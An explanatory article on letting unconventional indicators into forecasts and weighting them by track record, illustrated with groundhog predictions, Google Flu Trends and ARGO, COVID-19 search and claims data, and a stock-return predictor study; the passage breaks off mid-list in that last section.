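# Admitting unconventional indicators into forecasts and weighting them by past performance

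## What it means to admit an indicator and give it a weight

A forecast usually relies on indicators, which are measurable quantities used to predict an outcome. For example, a forecaster might use the temperature in February to predict the temperature in March. Statisticians also call indicators signals or predictors. Every field has its customary indicators, but people also propose unconventional ones, which standard practice does not use or whose link to the outcome has no accepted explanation. A forecaster can reject these in advance, or admit them and weight each one by how well it has predicted the outcome so far.

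Admitting an indicator and giving it a weight are separate decisions that people easily confuse. An admission rule determines which indicators may enter the forecasting model. A weight is the number that determines how much an admitted indicator moves the final forecast. People who call an indicator absurd often imagine it having a large weight, which admission alone does not give it.

### Groundhogs in the model

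On 2 February each year, crowds in the United States and Canada gather to watch groundhogs. By tradition, a groundhog that sees its shadow predicts six more weeks of winter, and otherwise spring will come early. For fun, NOAA, the US government's weather and oceans agency, ranked nineteen groundhogs and stand-ins by how well their predictions from 2005 to 2024 matched average US temperatures in March. Staten Island Chuck, of New York, came first with 85%. A bronze statue of a prairie dog came third with 75%. Punxsutawney Phil, the most famous groundhog, scored 35%.

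Each February, a forecaster has to state the probability that March will be warmer than average. Admitting the groundhog's shadow as an indicator means giving it a column in the spreadsheet beside the temperature data. Its weight is the number of percentage points by which a shadow moves the probability. If the forecaster admits the shadow with a weight of zero, it has no effect on this year's forecast, but it may affect next year's because new results can change the weight.

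An indicator's weight should depend on its incremental value, which is the accuracy it adds to a model that already contains the other indicators (here, the knowledge that March is usually warm). It would therefore be a mistake to give Chuck a large weight and Phil a small one based on NOAA's ranking alone. Countdown to Groundhog Day's *Staten Island Chuck*, which lists his calls year by year, shows that he forecast an early spring in 19 of the 20 graded years, all but 2014. Forecasting an early spring every year would have scored either 80% or 90%, compared with Chuck's 85%, because warm Marches are common. The background page *Groundhog Day* lists Phil's shadow alongside US temperatures for 1988 to 2012, and 20 of those 25 Marches were above average, some only slightly. Most of Chuck's accuracy comes from this base rate, and his incremental value can hardly be large because he almost never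 changes his forecast.

Phil was right in 12 of the 25 years and the painted sign in 20, counting the one March that tied with the average as not warm. But March was warm in all seven years when Phil saw no shadow, compared with 13 of the 18 years when he saw one. So despite his poor score, Phil has some apparent incremental value, at least in hindsight, while the champion has almost none. *Groundhog Day* nonetheless says Phil has "no predictive skill", and all five Marches that weren't warm would fall in shadow years by chance about one time in six.

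Phil's score also depends on how spring is defined. *Broadscale Assessment of Groundhog (Marmota monax) Predictions of Spring Onset* (2021) dated spring by a phenological indicator, one based on the yearly timing of events in plant and animal life, and found him 52% accurate. NOAA's *Groundhog Day Forecasts and Climate History* uses national temperatures and rates him 30% accurate over a recent ten years. These figures do not contradict each other, because they use different measures and cover different periods. But a forecaster who wants to weight Phil by his record has to choose the outcome and the period first, preferably before looking at the scores.

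### The case for admitting widely

An indicator outside the model has a weight of exactly zero, and later evidence cannot change that because nobody is comparing the indicator with the outcomes. Similarly, under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, a hypothesis with prior odds of zero stays at zero. The theorem multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

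Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.1% to the hypothesis that an odd indicator calls fifty-fifty events correctly 75% of the time, and 99.9% to the hypothesis that it does no better than a coin toss. The indicator is then right 17 times in 20. That record is about 123 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second (0.75¹⁷ × 0.25³ against 0.5²⁰), so the probability that the indicator works rises from 0.1% to about 11%. Another twenty results like these would raise it to about 94%. A forecaster who started at zero would stay at zero however many results came in. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true.

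Admitting too few indicators has caused problems in practice. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, compares it to putting on blinkers and gives an example from research on why some countries grow richer than others. The three main explanations were geography, trade and institutions. Influential early papers each considered only a limited number of models. Some concluded that institutions were the only robust driver of development, while another found that trade dominated. Later analyses averaged over many models and found all three explanations important. The early papers probably disagreed in large part because of what each one admitted into its models.

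Those later analyses used Bayesian model averaging. The forecaster considers models with different combinations of indicators, computes how probable each model is given the data, and averages their predictions by those probabilities. With a single doubtful indicator there are two models, one that includes it and one that does not. If the model that includes it has a probability of 0.2 given the data, and the indicator's weight in that model is 0.5, its weight in the averaged forecast is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Exclusion is only provisional under this procedure, because a better record raises the 0.2. Steel recommends this procedure over methods that keep every indicator in the model and pull all the weights towards zero. The argument here holds for either approach, because in both a weight near zero can grow.

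Averaging still requires judgement from the forecaster. Steel warns that the model probabilities are typically quite sensitive to the assumptions made before seeing the data, and that this sensitivity does not disappear as the sample grows. Someone who admits a groundhog as an indicator still has to judge how plausible it is, but gives the answer as a number instead of a yes or no.

### The case for screening first

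Each extra candidate raises the chance that at least one will match past outcomes by luck. A fair coin has about a 2% chance of matching 15 or more of 20 outcomes. With nineteen coins, one for each of NOAA's contestants, the chance that at least one does so is about a third.

A model that gives weight to such matches is overfitting. It fits coincidences in past data, so it is less accurate on new data. The risk is greatest when indicators outnumber outcomes. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes medical research that tries to separate cancer patients from healthy people by the activity of their genes. The researchers usually have fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 gene measurements for each. With so many measurements and so few patients, a model can combine the genes in a way that sorts the known patients perfectly but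 does not help classify new ones.

A common remedy is to rank the candidates by how strongly each correlates with the outcome and drop those at the bottom. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.) Guyon and Elisseeff defend this practice because it takes little computation and is robust against overfitting. They argue that it introduces some bias, but its results may vary much less from one sample to another. *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* shows that, under certain conditions, the probability that all the important indicators pass the screen approaches one as observations accumulate.

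Those conditions can fail in ordinary data. *A note on marginal correlation based screening* (Dutta and Roy, 2017) gives simple examples with correlated indicators in which important indicators drop out with high probability. In one example, every pair of indicators has the same correlation. Important indicators can drop out because indicators that matter jointly may look weak or irrelevant one by one (*Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, 2025). Guyon and Elisseeff offer an extreme case with two indicators, each equal to 0 or 1, and an outcome that occurs exactly when the two differ. Neither indicator helps predict the outcome alone, but the two together determine it.

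Screening indicators by correlation is also a poor guard against luck if the screen uses the same outcomes that later set the weights. The forecaster has still tried every candidate, and the survivors will include the luckiest. A screen on outside grounds, such as whether anyone can describe a mechanism, does reduce the number of tries, but it again fixes the weight of every excluded indicator at zero, whatever its later performance. How much screening helps depends largely on the ratio of candidates to outcomes. With two odd indicators and 500 outcomes, exclusion gains almost nothing, because the forecaster can identify a useless indicator from its record. With 500 odd indicators and twenty outcomes, admitting them all on equal terms is close to hopeless unless something restrains the weights.

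### Why past correlation is the wrong weight

Suppose the forecaster admits two indicators of March's temperature, February's temperature and February's ice-cream sales, and standardises all three quantities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For illustration, assume that the correlation with March's temperature is r₁ = 0.5 for February's temperature and r₂ = 0.3 for ice-cream sales, and that the correlation between the two indicators is r₁₂ = 0.6.

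Least-squares regression picks the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. For an indicator used alone, that weight equals its correlation with the outcome, so ice-cream sales alone would get 0.3. With both indicators in the model, the weights b₁ (for February's temperature) and b₂ (for ice cream) have to satisfy two equations at once:

r₁ = b₁ + r₁₂·b₂

r₂ = b₂ + r₁₂·b₁

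Each correlation is thus an indicator's own weight plus a part that it owes to its overlap with the other indicator. Solving the pair gives the formulas printed in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*:

b₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂·r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

b₂ = (r₂ − r₁₂·r₁) / (1 − r₁₂²)

For ice cream, the numerator is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so its weight is 0. For February's temperature, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32, and dividing by 0.64 gives a weight of 0.5. People buy more ice cream in a warm February, and a warm February tends to come before a warm March. Once the model includes February's temperature, the sales figures don't improve the forecast. A forecaster who used the correlations themselves as weights would count February's warmth twice.

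Two indicators together explain more or less of the variance in March temperatures depending on how much they overlap. The table pairs February's temperature with three other indicators in turn, and its last column gives the share of the variance each pair explains. February's temperature has a correlation of 0.5 with March temperatures throughout, so it explains 25% by itself.

| Second indicator | r₂ | r₁₂ | b₁ | b₂ | Explained by both |
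|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-cream sales | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 25% |
| An indicator unrelated to February's temperature | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 34% |
| Waste heat from buildings near the thermometer | 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.47 | 39% |

Waste heat, in the bottom row, has no correlation with the weather in March, so a correlation screen would have excluded it. Yet it improves the forecast more than either of the other indicators, because it distorts the thermometer reading and a negative weight subtracts the distortion. Statisticians call this suppression. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the classical definition, an indicator that has zero correlation with the outcome but still increases the fit of the whole model.

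An indicator that overlaps with another is not always redundant. If two thermometers measure the same temperature with independent errors, the average of their readings has less noise than a single reading, by a factor of √2 according to Guyon and Elisseeff's calculation.

The regression weight is also a limited measure of an indicator's worth. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* cautions that researchers who look only at the weights may dismiss an indicator that carries much of the same information as the forecast. Ice cream has a weight of zero only while temperature is in the model. If the thermometer breaks and temperature is no longer available, the weight of ice cream returns to 0.3, which is a modest reason to keep ice cream in the data.

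### Weights from a short record

The formulas treat the correlations as known, but the forecaster has to estimate them. When indicators overlap heavily, small errors in the correlations cause large errors in the weights. If two indicators correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.5 each with the outcome, both get a weight of 0.26. If one indicator's correlation with the outcome is instead estimated at 0.4, an error that can arise by chance in a record of twenty observations, its weight falls to −0.77 and the other's rises to 1.23.

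Shrinkage is the usual remedy for a short or noisy record. It pulls the estimated weights towards zero, or towards equality. One method adds a penalty to the average squared error, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a large weight must improve the fit enough to offset its penalty. With a penalty factor of 0.5, the two cases above give weights of 0.20 and 0.20, then 0.27 and 0.09. The slip still changes the weights, but it no longer reverses the sign of one of them. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which Guyon and Elisseeff also discuss, can set some of them to exactly zero. This screens indicators by their record, and the forecaster can reverse the screening by refitting the model when more outcomes are in.

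An out-of-sample test checks whether the resulting weights are any good, using data that played no part in choosing the indicators or setting their weights. Rossi (2019) recommends such tests in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* because judging a model on the data that shaped it invites overfitting. A backtest, which replays a forecasting method on past dates using only what was known at each date, is often not out-of-sample. Someone who picks Chuck for his 85% in NOAA's ranking and then replays his calls from 2005 has already used the outcomes to pick him. A fair test of Chuck begins with his calls for 2025 (early spring) and 2026 (long winter), which are too few to show much about his accuracy.

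The test also needs a score. A common score for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a warm March 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if March is warm and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is not. If she believes the probability is 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 100% instead, her expected score is worse, at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. A score is called a proper scoring rule if forecasters do best in expectation by stating what they believe. A count of right calls lacks this property because it gives 80% and 100% the same mark.

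Calibration means only that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among the Marches that a forecaster gives an 80% chance of being warm, about 80% should be warm. A forecaster who said 80% every year from 1988 to 2012 would have been perfectly calibrated without using any indicator.

We can apply the same procedure to Phil's shadow, using the years in *Groundhog Day* and setting the weights from 1988 to 1999. Ten of those twelve Marches were warm, so a forecaster who ignores Phil gives a warm March an 83% chance every year from 2000 on. A forecaster who uses Phil gives it 71% after a shadow (five warm Marches out of seven) and 100% after no shadow (five out of five). Over 2000 to 2012, the forecaster who ignores Phil has a Brier score of 0.182 and the one who uses Phil has a better score of 0.168, so the shadow improved the out-of-sample forecasts.

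This is weak evidence, because only two of the thirteen test years had no shadow. Had one of those two Marches been cool, the scores would have been 0.233 without Phil and 0.245 with him, largely because of the overconfident 100% forecast, which shrinkage would have pulled back towards 83%. A forecaster could also pick a dividing year other than 2000 to get a more favourable result, and Rossi notes that even out-of-sample procedures may be subject to strategic data mining in finite samples. The larger record is a better guide. Lakehead University's *Groundhog Day* (2022) describes how Michael Rennie and his students, whose study put Phil at 52%, gathered over 530 observations from 33 locations and found that the predictions were no better than a coin toss.

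A long record helps only if the relation between indicator and outcome lasts. Rossi compares US inflation with forecasts from the Federal Reserve and from a regular survey of professional forecasters. Both were too low between 1970 and 1980, then consistently too high for two decades. An analyst who had learned from the 1970s to raise each forecast would have made the later ones worse. Rossi therefore prefers local measures of accuracy, which follow performance over time, to one average over the whole record. A short window reveals such a change sooner but leaves fewer outcomes for estimating the weights.

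## Disease surveillance: Google searches from Flu Trends to COVID-19

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks influenza through a network of doctors, who report what share of their patients have flu-like symptoms. Collecting the reports takes time, so the CDC publishes each week's figure one to two weeks late. Google can count web searches within about a day. In November 2008 it launched Google Flu Trends, which used the volume of certain searches to estimate the CDC's figure before the CDC published it.

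Flu is a good subject for testing an unconventional indicator such as web searches. Official figures come out every week, so a forecaster soon learns how well each indicator has done.

### How Google chose its queries

In 2009, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and did not filter them by subject, because they worried that filtering might discard valuable data. They also wanted a check on the method. If the best queries turned out to have nothing to do with flu, that would be evidence against it.

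1. For each query, they computed its share of all searches in each region in each week. Call this share Q.
2. They fitted a separate model for each query in each of nine US regions, 450 million models in all. Each model had the form logit(I) = α·logit(Q) + error, where I is the CDC's share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, α is the weight, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) turns a share into log-odds.
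3. Each region had 128 weeks of flu-season data. They fitted each model to 96 of those weeks and correlated its estimates with the CDC's figures for the other 32, then repeated this until every week had been in the held-out part once. That gave each query 36 correlations, four in each of nine regions, which they averaged into one score.
4. They ranked the queries by score and added together the shares of the top few, trying different numbers of queries. The fit was best with 45.
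5. They fitted one final model to all 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions), with the combined share of the 45 queries as its only indicator.

All 45 queries concerned flu or related illnesses, although the procedure used no prior knowledge of flu. Of the next 55, 19 were unrelated to flu, including queries about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations", to the sum sharply reduced accuracy. The basketball queries were left out because they ranked below a cut-off that Ginsberg and colleagues had chosen by fit, not because anyone removed them by hand.

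They then tested the final model on 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, that they had not used in the selection. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The test was properly out-of-sample, but weaker than it looks. The 1,152 data points used in the selection cover only four winters, and neighbouring weeks and regions resemble each other. If, for illustration, those points held no more information than 20 independent observations, about one random series in a million would correlate with flu at 0.85 or above by chance, so 50 million queries would produce about 50 such matches. The test weeks added only one more full winter, and a query that tracked winter rather than flu would have passed.

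Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are at the right level. A model that always gave double the true figure would have a perfect correlation of 1.

### The failures of 2009 and 2011–13

A new strain of influenza, swine flu, reached the United States in the spring of 2009, outside the usual flu season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared the Flu Trends estimates with the CDC's figures. The correlation was 0.91 before the pandemic and 0.29 from the end of March to the start of August 2009. Over the whole pandemic period, up to December, it was also 0.91, but the estimates were too low by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

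Part of the problem was that queries about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, made up 48% of the search volume in the model. Searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" had followed flu closely in earlier years but fell well behind it in 2009, while "symptoms of flu" continued to track it. The model also left out the obvious new query, "swine flu". Cook and colleagues explain that such queries do not correlate with flu in previous seasons, and the selection procedure chose queries only by their past correlation.

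Google retrained the model in September 2009 with data from the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 queries, only 11 of which were in the old one, and most of its search volume came from queries about symptoms. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but Google had used data from that wave to train it. The second wave, from August to December, is a fairer test, though the training data included its first six weeks. For that wave, the new version's correlation was 0.985, compared with 0.916 for the old one, and its typical error was less than a third as large.

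The retrained model made the opposite error, overestimating flu. In early 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that Flu Trends' estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*).

Flu Trends was overestimating flu before its errors made headlines. Between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, its estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the 2011–12 season it overshot by more than 50%. A projection from three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu than Flu Trends did. This comparison is damning because the purpose of Flu Trends was to improve on late official data.

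Flu Trends still improved flu estimates when combined with CDC data. On out-of-sample weeks, its own estimates differed from the CDC's figure by an average of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a model that used only lagged CDC data and the time of year. A model that combined both sources and accounted for Flu Trends' recent errors had an average error of 0.23 points, about a quarter less than the model without Flu Trends.

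An inaccurate estimate can still help a forecaster if its errors follow a pattern. Suppose Flu Trends always estimates 50% too high, reporting 3% when the true figure is 2%. A forecaster who has compared its past estimates with outcomes can multiply the new one by two-thirds and get the right answer. Flu Trends' actual errors also followed patterns. One week's error helped to predict the next week's, and the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year. The official figures needed to correct them arrived every week.

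### When the search engine changes

A common explanation for the upward drift in the estimates was that alarming news about flu had led healthy people to search for it on Google. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this possibility in 2009. News coverage may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it does not easily explain errors that lasted more than two years, and the model had worked adequately during earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu.

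Changes to the search engine are a more likely cause. Google revises it constantly, and its search blog listed 86 changes for June and July 2012. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional searches, so a person who typed a general question about flu might then be shown a search for treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which may have led more people to look up the difference between a cold and flu. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors.

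The evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 queries or the raw data, so outsiders could not rerun the model without the suspect terms. But the mechanism is plausible and it applies widely. A weight describes the relation between an indicator and an outcome at the time of the data. If a company changes how it produces the indicator, the same number can come to mean something else, and the old weight becomes wrong even though the disease behaves as before. Outsiders often have no way of knowing when this has happened, except from the errors. (A public signal can also drift because people manipulate it on purpose. That does not seem to have happened to Flu Trends.)

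Google redesigned the Flu Trends algorithm after the 2012–13 season, partly to dampen the effect of unusual media coverage. Lazer and colleagues were unconvinced by the results in 2013–14. Google discontinued the service in 2015.

### ARGO

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) offers a repair from outside Google and lists three flaws in the original design of Flu Trends. Flu Trends did not update its weights as new CDC reports came in. It added all its queries into one sum, so it could not reduce the weight of a single query that had stopped tracking flu. It also ignored past flu levels, including their seasonal pattern.

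ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data", addresses all three. An autoregression predicts a quantity from its own past values. Every week, ARGO picks new weights by making the following expression as small as possible over the previous 104 weeks:

Σₜ (yₜ − μ − Σⱼ αⱼ·yₜ₋ⱼ − Σᵢ βᵢ·Xᵢₜ)² + λ·(Σⱼ |αⱼ| + Σᵢ |βᵢ|)

Here yₜ is the CDC's figure for week t in log-odds, μ is a constant, the weights αⱼ apply to the CDC's figures for each of the past 52 weeks, and the weights βᵢ apply to the logged volumes Xᵢₜ of 100 search queries. The first part is the squared error, and the second is a shrinkage penalty of strength λ on the absolute size of the weights.

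ARGO thus estimates 152 weights from 104 outcomes, which could not determine the weights without the penalty. The penalty sets most of them to exactly zero. ARGO gave a nonzero weight to an average of only 14 of the 100 queries each week. Yang and colleagues explain that many queries add no information once the model includes the recent official figures.

The admission rule was almost as loose as Google's. The 100 queries came from Google Correlate, a public tool that returned the queries whose volume best matched a given series. The appendix, *Supporting Information* (Yang, 2015), gives the full lists. The March 2009 list includes "virginia wrestling", "aloha ski" and "college basketball standings", whose volume had happened to track flu over five ordinary winters. None of these are in the May 2010 list, probably because the pandemic had meanwhile caused a large flu outbreak outside the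 winter sports season.

The type of shrinkage mattered a lot. On data from 2007 to 2009, which they used to settle the design, the researchers compared the absolute penalty described above with a penalty on the squared weights, which makes weights small but never exactly zero. They divided the typical error of each version by that of a naive method that repeats the CDC's figure for the previous week. The ratio was 0.64 for the absolute penalty and 1.17 for the squared one, so with this many doubtful indicators, keeping all of them at small weights was worse than ignoring the searches and repeating the previous week's figure.

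The table gives Yang's results for later years, again relative to the naive method, so values below 1 are better. "Past three weeks" is an autoregression on the last three CDC figures.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Flu Trends alone | 2.00 | 0.70 | 4.39 | 0.71 |
| Past three weeks | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
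| Past three weeks and Flu Trends | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.17 | 0.90 |

ARGO had the lowest error over the whole period and in both winter seasons shown. The combination in the last row had a lower error during the 2009 pandemic, but Google may have trained Flu Trends on some of those weeks.

ARGO also corrected its errors quickly. It underestimated flu at the start of the pandemic because levels are usually low at that time of year. The following week, it shifted weight from past flu figures to searches. In the 2012–13 season, when an unprecedented surge of searches caused errors in every method that used them, ARGO missed the peak by one week and Flu Trends missed it by about four.

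These are backtests, since ARGO did not exist in 2009. The CDC revises its figures for weeks after first publishing them, and a forecaster at the time would have had only the early versions, so the table uses data as first published wherever they were available. Using these data instead of the final figures raised ARGO's typical error only slightly, from 0.21 to about 0.22 percentage points. The error of the naive method, which depends entirely on the latest official figure, rose from 0.35 to 0.39.

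The search data are less stable because Google changes the historical series in Google Trends, its public source of search volumes, as it rescales them and updates its algorithms. Yang downloaded the same queries on 25 days in April 2015 and got a somewhat different history each time. ARGO's accuracy varied only a little across the downloads, but the accuracy of a method that relied more heavily on searches varied two to three times as much.

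Comparing ARGO with the three-week autoregression does not isolate what the searches contributed, because ARGO also uses a full year of past flu figures and a shrinkage penalty. The last two rows of the table give a cleaner comparison, since they differ only in whether they include Flu Trends. Adding Flu Trends lowered the error by 14% over the whole period but raised it in 2012–13.

Later versions extended the approach to smaller areas, where search data are noisier. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2019) reports 30% less error across US regions than the best alternative tested. For individual states, *Use Internet Search Data to Accurately Track State-Level Influenza Epidemics* (2020) reports up to 28% lower squared error and finds that Flu Trends did not beat the naive method in any season. In both cases, the developers ran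 the comparison themselves.

### COVID-19: the same model with and without each indicator

In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) directly measured the incremental value of individual indicators. They added one indicator at a time to a simple model that used only past COVID-19 cases, and compared the forecasts. This differs from weighting whole epidemic models by their recent errors, because the model stays fixed and only the indicator changes.

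The forecasts were of cases per 100,000 people, averaged over seven days, in 306 US hospital regions. They looked 7 to 21 days ahead and ran from June to December 2020. The cases-only model used the current case rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier. Each enlarged model added one other indicator, measured on the same three days. The model was basic, but it performed about as well as many of the leading models that teams were submitting to the official US collection of COVID-19 forecasts.

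For every forecast date, they re-estimated the weights from the previous 21 days only. A single region supplies very little data in that time, so they pooled the regions and used the same weights everywhere, which gave 21 × 306 = 6,426 observations for at most six weights and a constant. They had many observations for few weights, the reverse of ARGO's situation, and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights generally did not help.

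Each forecast consisted of seven quantiles, values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities from 2.5% to 97.5%. The weighted interval score is the sum of a penalty for each quantile, which depends on how far the outcome is from the quantile and on which side. Suppose the 90% quantile is 50 cases. If the outcome is 60, the penalty is 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18. If the outcome is 40, the penalty is only 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2, because the forecast gave a 90% probability that the outcome would be below 50. The score is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better.

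The researchers chose five indicators that should plausibly change before a positive test reaches the official count, or at the same time. Three came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey on Facebook and one from Google searches.

| Indicator | Gain over cases only | While cases were rising |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor visits with confirmed COVID-19 | Among the largest at short range | No gain on average |
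| Doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, first claims source | Almost none | No gain on average, some very poor forecasts |
| Doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, second claims source | Among the largest at short range | No gain on average, some very poor forecasts |
| Share of people who know someone ill nearby (survey) | Moderate, and the largest at long range | No gain on average |
| Google searches for loss of smell or taste | Moderate | Better on average |

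Even the best models scored only about 20% better than a forecast of no change in cases, an advantage that fell to about 10% at three weeks, and the cases-only model already achieved part of that improvement. McDonald and colleagues also tried to predict hotspots, regions where cases would grow by at least 25% in a week. All five indicators improved these predictions, including the first symptom series, which had barely improved the case forecasts. The benefits for forecasting were less clear at the state level, perhaps because state case counts are less noisy and leave less for another indicator to add.

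The researchers also tested whether any extra column of numbers would have produced such small gains. A useless indicator can sometimes improve a model by accident, because noise in the data has an effect similar to shrinkage. They replaced each indicator with random values drawn from its own history and ran everything again. The fake indicators gave essentially no improvement over cases alone. This control is easy to run, and it rules out an explanation that a comparison with the cases-only model leaves open. It is especially useful for odd indicators, which have no well-understood mechanism to support them.

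The indicators mostly helped when cases were flat or falling, which is disappointing because health officials most need a warning when cases are about to rise. During upswings, only the Google searches beat the cases-only model on average. One reason may be that the indicators led cases less clearly in those periods.

A forecaster in July 2020 could not have obtained the gain from the Google data, because Google began to publish the series only in September 2020, and throughout that year it arrived at least a week late. McDonald and colleagues used the final values with no delay, reasoning that Google could in principle have released them at once. On the other hand, better treatment of the data might have shown a larger benefit. Google adds random noise to protect privacy and withholds values where the noise is large, so on average only 105 of the 306 regions had any data. The model counted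 the missing values as zero and gave all regions the same weights, although Google's scale differs between places.

### Data as first published

For the other four indicators, the models used only the figures available on each forecast date. Insurance claims keep arriving for weeks, so the first figure for a given day can differ a lot from the final one. When the researchers repeated the study with final data, the forecasts looked up to 10% better than they would have been in real use.

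Using final data also changed the ranking of the indicators. The two symptom series measure the same thing using claims from different companies, and they performed almost equally well on final data. The second was clearly better on data as first published, because it needed smaller revisions. A forecaster who set weights with revised data would have given the first series too much weight. The gains from adding an indicator are a few percent, so an error of up to 10% can determine whether it seems useful.

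Official statistics drift too. Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* whether case counts improve forecasts of hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. Cases are a very conventional indicator, since people usually test positive before they go to hospital. The researchers compared 224 models for California and 168 for Massachusetts on data up to June 2021, then tested the best of each type on data from the following year.

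Some of the winning models did much worse in the test. The states had changed their publication schedules, and weekends and holidays now showed zero cases. The team smoothed the data, selected the models again and repeated the test. They acknowledge that this made the test weaker, because they had already seen its results. Case counts had a plausible mechanism and a long history of use, but the benefit they added was small and inconsistent, even though the study used final data, which the researchers describe as an idealised setting.

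### A longer look at COVID-19 searches

McDonald and colleagues covered less than seven months. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, applied a similar comparison to several years of data. For eight pairings of search terms with official series, they forecast the official series up to 14 days ahead, with and without the search data. They did this in every 400-day window, training on the earlier part and testing on the later part.

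Adding the searches lowered the average error in four of the eight pairs. The largest reduction, about 9.9%, came from using "loss of smell" to predict US cases, the same kind of search that had done well in 2020. Searches for "covid vaccine" lowered the error for US vaccinations by about 2.6%, and "lockdown" lowered it for the strictness of US policy by about 0.9%. In the fourth pair, "loss of smell" and cases worldwide, the average error fell by 1.6%, but the searches helped in only 31% of the windows.

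In the other four pairs, the searches made the forecasts worse. The researchers included the search term "flu" as a stress test because it is seasonal and not specific to COVID-19, and it raised the error for US cases by about 15%. The model could screen out a useless indicator only through its general settings, which were the same for every pair.

The 9.9% is probably somewhat too high, because the official data were revised versions from 2024 and the eight pairs came from an earlier exploratory study, so the researchers had some idea which ones were promising. The gain was also uneven, with "loss of smell" improving the forecasts in 64% of the windows.

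One likely reason for the unevenness is that two groups of people search for "loss of smell". Some have lost their sense of smell and will soon test positive, so their searches rise before the case count does. Others have read in the news that it is a symptom, and they search more when cases are already high. Velichko and Mahmoud cite earlier studies that found each pattern, with searches leading cases by one to three weeks in some places and periods and following them in others. News coverage and public knowledge change the balance between the two groups, so the right weight for the indicator changes too, even if Google changes nothing.

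## Stock returns: predictors found by search against predictors backed by theory

People who want to keep absurd indicators out of a model often admit only those that have an explanation. The disease data can't be used to test whether this rule improves forecasts, because nearly all the searches that worked had an obvious link to illness. Stock markets are better suited to this. Financial economists have published more than 200 indicators that predict which stocks will do better than others, many with a supporting theory, and a computer can generate thousands more without one.

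A theory might help identify which indicators will last. Suppose that companies with a lot of debt have earned higher returns than others. One explanation is that investors demand a higher average return for holding these stocks because they lose money in recessions, when investors can least afford it. If so, the higher return is compensation for risk and should continue after everyone knows about it. Another explanation is that investors have been too pessimistic about these companies and underpriced their stocks, in which case the extra return should shrink once enough people notice the mistake. The economist John Cochrane argued in a textbook that understanding the sources of risk is the best hope of finding predictors that hold up on new data.

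### Matching 29,000 ratios to published predictors

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) compared predictors from peer-reviewed research with predictors found by a crude search through company accounts. They have revised the paper several times, including in March and December 2025.

1. They took 241 items from companies' annual accounts, such as inventories and long-term debt, and added each company's stock-market value. They divided these 242 quantities, and the yearly change in each, by 65 of the same quantities in turn. Without duplicates, this gave 29,315 ratios.
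2. For each ratio, they simulated a portfolio. Every June it bought the tenth of stocks with the highest ratio and sold short the tenth with the lowest (selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls). The portfolio's return shows how well the ratio separates good stocks from bad ones.
3. They took 173 published predictors and noted which years of data each original paper had used. For the same years, they selected every ratio whose portfolio had a t-statistic above 2 or below −2. The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, and a useless ratio passes this cut-off by chance about one time in 22. Some 6,000 ratios passed for each published predictor.
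4. They reversed the portfolios that had lost money, rescaled them all to an average return of 1% a month in the original years, and compared the returns in later years.

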